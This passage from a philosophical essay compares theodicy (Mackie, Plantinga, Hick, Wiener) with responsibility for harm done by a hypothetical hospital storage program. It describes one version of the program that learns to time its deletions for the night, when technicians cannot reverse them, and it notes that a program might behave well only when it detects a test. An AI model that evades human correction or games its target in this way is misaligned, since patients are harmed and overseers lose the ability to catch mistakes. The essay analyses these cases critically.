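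The patient can still complain about the programmers' conduct, though not dispute their existence. This complaint rests on a weaker principle than Mackie's: people are to blame for a serious harm if they could have prevented it without unreasonable sacrifice and knew or should have known of the danger, unless they had a good enough reason to allow it. The programmers can excuse themselves by arguing that they could not have prevented the harm or known of the danger, or they can justify allowing it by giving their reason. An all-powerful and all-knowing God has no such excuses, so believers have concentrated on justification.

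Plantinga can answer a charge of inconsistency by describing a reason God might have, but a hospital inquiry would need the programmers' actual reason. In another way, the programmers' task is easier than God's. Mackie argues that an omnipotent being can't excuse evil as a means to some good, since such a being could have the good without the means. People often can't avoid the means, as when a surgeon has to cut her patient or a hospital with a limited budget can't store everything forever.

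### Could a machine's autonomy justify the harm?

Aslantatar (2025), in *A new problem of evil?*, asks whether the autonomy of AI systems, much like human free will, may be justified even if it results in harm. Plantinga defends the freedom to choose between right and wrong, but the storage program has only operational autonomy. The hospital values that autonomy because technicians don't have to approve each deletion, and would give it up for any cheaper way to get the same result.

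Defenders of free will have often used machines to show what is missing without it. C. S. Lewis wrote that a world of creatures that worked like machines would hardly be worth creating. According to the encyclopedia, it would be ridiculous to praise a robot for recycling a can if its program left it no choice. On this view, the storage program's autonomy has no value in itself. The free will defence also applies most directly to evils that free agents choose, and the program did not freely choose to delete the scan. The deletion is therefore closer to an earthquake, which the defence has more trouble explaining.

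Something can justify a risk just by being useful, as a medicine does when it cures thousands of people and makes a few of them ill. But if autonomy is merely useful, the hospital has to weigh the technicians' time against the likely harm to patients, and it can't claim that autonomy is too valuable to be weighed this way.

A future machine that could judge its own aims might have a kind of autonomy that is valuable in itself, but its makers would not have to let it carry out every decision. Mackie asks why God does not leave people free when they will rightly but intervene when they begin to will wrongly. If God holds back because freedom outweighs the wrong, it is unclear why people should stop a murderer. People do stop murderers without thinking that freedom is worthless. Similarly, a hospital could value a machine's capacity to think for itself and still not allow it to delete medical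 records.

The comparison with free will also raises a question of fairness. The vaccine protects the same girl who feels the needle. The injured patient may have gained a little from cheaper storage, as other patients did, but she suffered nearly all the harm, and nobody had asked her whether she accepted the risk. Most victims of human wrongdoing at least have free will themselves, and many believers expect God to make up for the victims' suffering after death. The hospital can pay the patient compensation, but this may not restore her health.

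### The same good without the risk

Mackie's question is harder for the programmers to answer than for Plantinga's God. Plantinga argues that not even God can determine a choice without making it unfree. But the storage program's state and input determine what it does, and even List's argument that some machines have free will does not deny this. It is therefore logically possible to make a program that always chooses well. Making the program's choices random would not give the programmers a better answer, because nobody would value a deletion more for being random.

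The programmers can reply that they lack the skill to write a perfect program, and that any program able to do the job would probably go wrong at least once. The second claim resembles transworld depravity, but it is about software and budgets, and testing can support or refute it. It also gives the programmers a reason to limit the damage the program can do when it goes wrong.

A recent argument about God suggests how they could do so. In *The opposition of omnibenevolence towards evil*, Cohen (2025) accepts Plantinga's view of freedom but argues that God could have created people with only "morally innocent freedom". These people would have real alternatives, but none would be wrong or obligatory. They could choose between two harmless walks, for example, but never between helping someone and hurting him. If freedom to choose between right and wrong were worth twice as much as this innocent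 freedom, God could make up the difference by creating twice as many innocent people.

Plantinga asks only whether God could remove an evil without removing a good that outweighs it. Cohen thinks a good being should also consider replacing that good with another of equal value. Cohen's argument fails if freedom to do right or wrong is so valuable that no amount of innocent freedom could equal it. A believer might say this about human freedom, but nobody is likely to say it about permission to delete the last copy of a scan.

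The programmers could give the storage program innocent options by letting it delete only files that have another readable copy. It would still work without supervision, and if it could no longer free enough space, the hospital could buy another disk. This removes most of the case for accepting the risk in version A. Version B shows that innocent options are harder to guarantee than they seem, since choosing the hour of a deletion seems harmless until one knows when the technicians work. The programmers could keep every deleted file for a month so that a deletion at a bad hour could be undone.

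Doing the same is much harder for an agent that writes its own code or deals with people, because nobody can list its harmless actions in advance. Restricting such an agent may make it much less useful. Its makers then have to trade benefit against risk, and show that the benefit is large enough and that they have not imposed the risk on people who gain nothing from it.

### Soul-making

The philosopher John Hick tried to justify suffering by what it allows people to become. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick* explains that he drew on Irenaeus, an early Christian writer, to argue that God created people morally immature and left them to grow. Hick compares them to children, whose upbringing aims at more than immediate pleasure, rather than to pets, whose owners want them to be comfortable.

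In *Philosophy of Religion* (1963), excerpted in PEPED's *Extract 1* (2012), Hick imagines a world without suffering. A murderer's knife turns to paper, stolen money reappears in the bank, and a falling climber floats to the ground. Nobody could be brave or generous there, because nobody would ever be in danger or need. The laws of nature would also have to keep changing to protect people, so there could be no science. Hick concludes that people need a world with stable laws and real dangers to develop moral character.

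A designer could similarly argue that a machine has to make real mistakes to learn, but learning is not the same as moral growth. Version B learned how to avoid correction from having its deletions reversed. A designer who claims that her machine is growing up therefore has to show that it is becoming better at caring for patients, not just at reaching its target.

Hick's argument also works less well when one party suffers so that another can improve. *Evil and the God of Love*, in which he set out his theory, offers the hope that God will eventually win everyone over, so that those who suffer will share in the final good. The injured patient has no such assurance. Her injury may lead engineers to improve the program, but this will mainly help other people. It might also make the hospital's staff more careful. But Mackie points out that a world with suffering contains callousness and cowardice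 as well as sympathy and courage. The hospital's managers, for example, might hide the records.

*A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* (1976) states the condition for such a justification: someone who brings about an apparent evil may still be good if that evil is necessary for an ultimate good that he brings about. The patient's injury was not necessary, because engineers can build something like the world that Hick thought would be useless for moral growth, such as a test copy of the archive in which every deleted file is restored and no patient depends on any scan.

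Hick's objection to a painless world still has some force. A program trained only in an archive where deleted files always come back might learn that deleting files does no harm. Engineers can correct this by penalising the program whenever a simulated patient comes to harm. God could not teach people in quite this way, because their pain would be real.

Hick's idea of "epistemic distance" has a closer parallel in engineering. He thinks God stays distant enough for people to doubt God's existence, so that they can respond to God freely. Testers have a related reason to hide a test from the program being tested, which might behave well only when it detects one. This is a good argument for realistic tests, but not for letting a program learn by treating real patients.

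### Wiener's golem

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener compared God with the makers of machines. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. The golem of his title is a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life in Jewish legend. A review in The Harvard Crimson observed that religion was secondary in the book because Wiener's main concern was how people could live with their machines.

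One of Wiener's examples was a program that learned to play draughts (checkers) and, for a time, could beat its inventor. Wiener asked whether any creator could play a real game against his own creature, as God seems to do with the Devil in the Book of Job. He thought God could do so only if he was less than omnipotent, since an omnipotent God would have no chance of losing. Mackie asks a related question, whether an omnipotent being could make something it could not control. This is a paradox for God, but a mechanic can make an uncontrollable machine without contradiction.

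Wiener also retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a magic charm to wish for £200. They receive the money as compensation when their son dies in an accident at work. Wiener considers such magic dangerous because it grants what people ask for, which may not be what they want. Version A did much the same when it gave the hospital the free space it had asked for.

The comparison does not make Wiener more willing to excuse the makers. He criticises "gadget worshippers", who are attracted to machines partly because they can blame a machine for a dangerous decision. In an earlier article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he warned that learning machines may develop strategies that baffle their programmers. Philosophers now discuss this worry as the responsibility gap.

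### Who answers for harm that nobody foresaw?

Andreas Matthias in 2004 and Robert Sparrow in 2007 gave the best-known arguments for a responsibility gap. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, examines the general argument, which can be set out like this:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and enough knowledge of what it might do.
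2. When an autonomous system does something unforeseen, its makers and users may lack that control and knowledge.
3. The system is not morally responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is morally responsible for some of the harm that such systems do.

Having a maker does not by itself excuse an agent. Alexander (2024) points out in *Domains of Uncertainty* that legal ideas about knowledge, intent and moral agency developed when people widely believed that human intelligence was itself created. A judge could believe that God had made a thief and still punish him, because she thought he could have chosen not to steal. But the storage program can't weigh right against wrong, so to find who is responsible, we have to look at the people behind it.

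One reply to the responsibility gap is that people are often to blame for their own ignorance. If the hospital's programmers did not know that stored files become corrupted, they should have found out. This reply covers many accidents, but Porter imagines one that it does not cover. A care home uses robots that help residents stand and that adapt to each person's preferences. Tom, a resident, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard and hurt him. Specialists had helped make the robots safe, and nobody seems to have been negligent.

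Porter replies that people can be responsible for handing a task to a system even if they don't foresee what it will do. A drunk driver may have little control when he crashes, but he is responsible because he decided to drink and drive. Similarly, the people who introduced the lifting robots did not foresee the effect of a lawnmower, but Porter traces responsibility for the harm to their decision to let an adaptive machine handle frail residents.

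She separates this kind of responsibility from blame. People deserve blame if they were negligent or if their purpose did not justify the risk they imposed on others. The robots were meant to help residents and spare staff exhausting work, so the decision to use them may have been justified. If it was, nobody deserves blame for Tom's injury, although the injury is still attributable to the people who decided to use the robots.

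A defender of the responsibility gap might object that Porter has only renamed the gap, since nobody is to blame. But a lack of blame is a problem only if somebody did wrong, and in this version of the case nobody did. It also seems reasonable to expect those who chose the robots to explain what happened, help Tom and reconsider whether to keep using them. They would have to do this even if their decision was justified, just as Hick's God shares responsibility for evil despite having a good reason to allow it.

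Porter also holds that the people who use a system share responsibility with those who design and approve it. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2024) would give the machine a share too. The paper treats responsibility as a social role whose purpose is to encourage good behaviour, so a machine can have it without free will or consciousness. However, it leaves ultimate responsibility with the people who create, deploy and regulate the system. The machine's share then amounts to little more than a requirement that it work properly. This is useful for engineers, but it gives an injured person nobody new to turn to.

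Version A has no responsibility gap. The programmers wrote the rule and could have worked out that it would sometimes delete the only readable copy of a file. The hospital shares the blame if it knew the rule and did not ask what would happen when an original was unreadable.

Version B is a better candidate, because nobody foresaw that it would move its deletions to the night. The move also mattered, since the technicians would probably have restored the scan if the program had deleted it during the day. Suppose the supplier knew that the program learned which deletions lasted, but not that technicians were restoring files. Suppose also that the hospital knew about the technicians, but not that the program was learning from them. Neither knew enough to predict the result, so each could claim to have been surprised.

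The supplier had built a program that would look for ways to make deletions last, so it should have asked the hospital what people might do to reverse them. The hospital was relying on its technicians to catch mistakes, so it should have asked the supplier whether the program could get round them. If neither asked these simple questions, both were negligent. Even if no reasonable person would have thought to ask, both accepted the risk of letting a program that learns delete medical records. That risk is hard to justify, because they could easily have restricted the program to files with another readable copy.

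Their actions afterwards matter too. For some months, staff could see files disappearing mostly at night. By the time the program deleted the scan, the hospital may have had enough evidence to discover the pattern. A manager who noticed it and did nothing could no longer say the harm was unforeseen.
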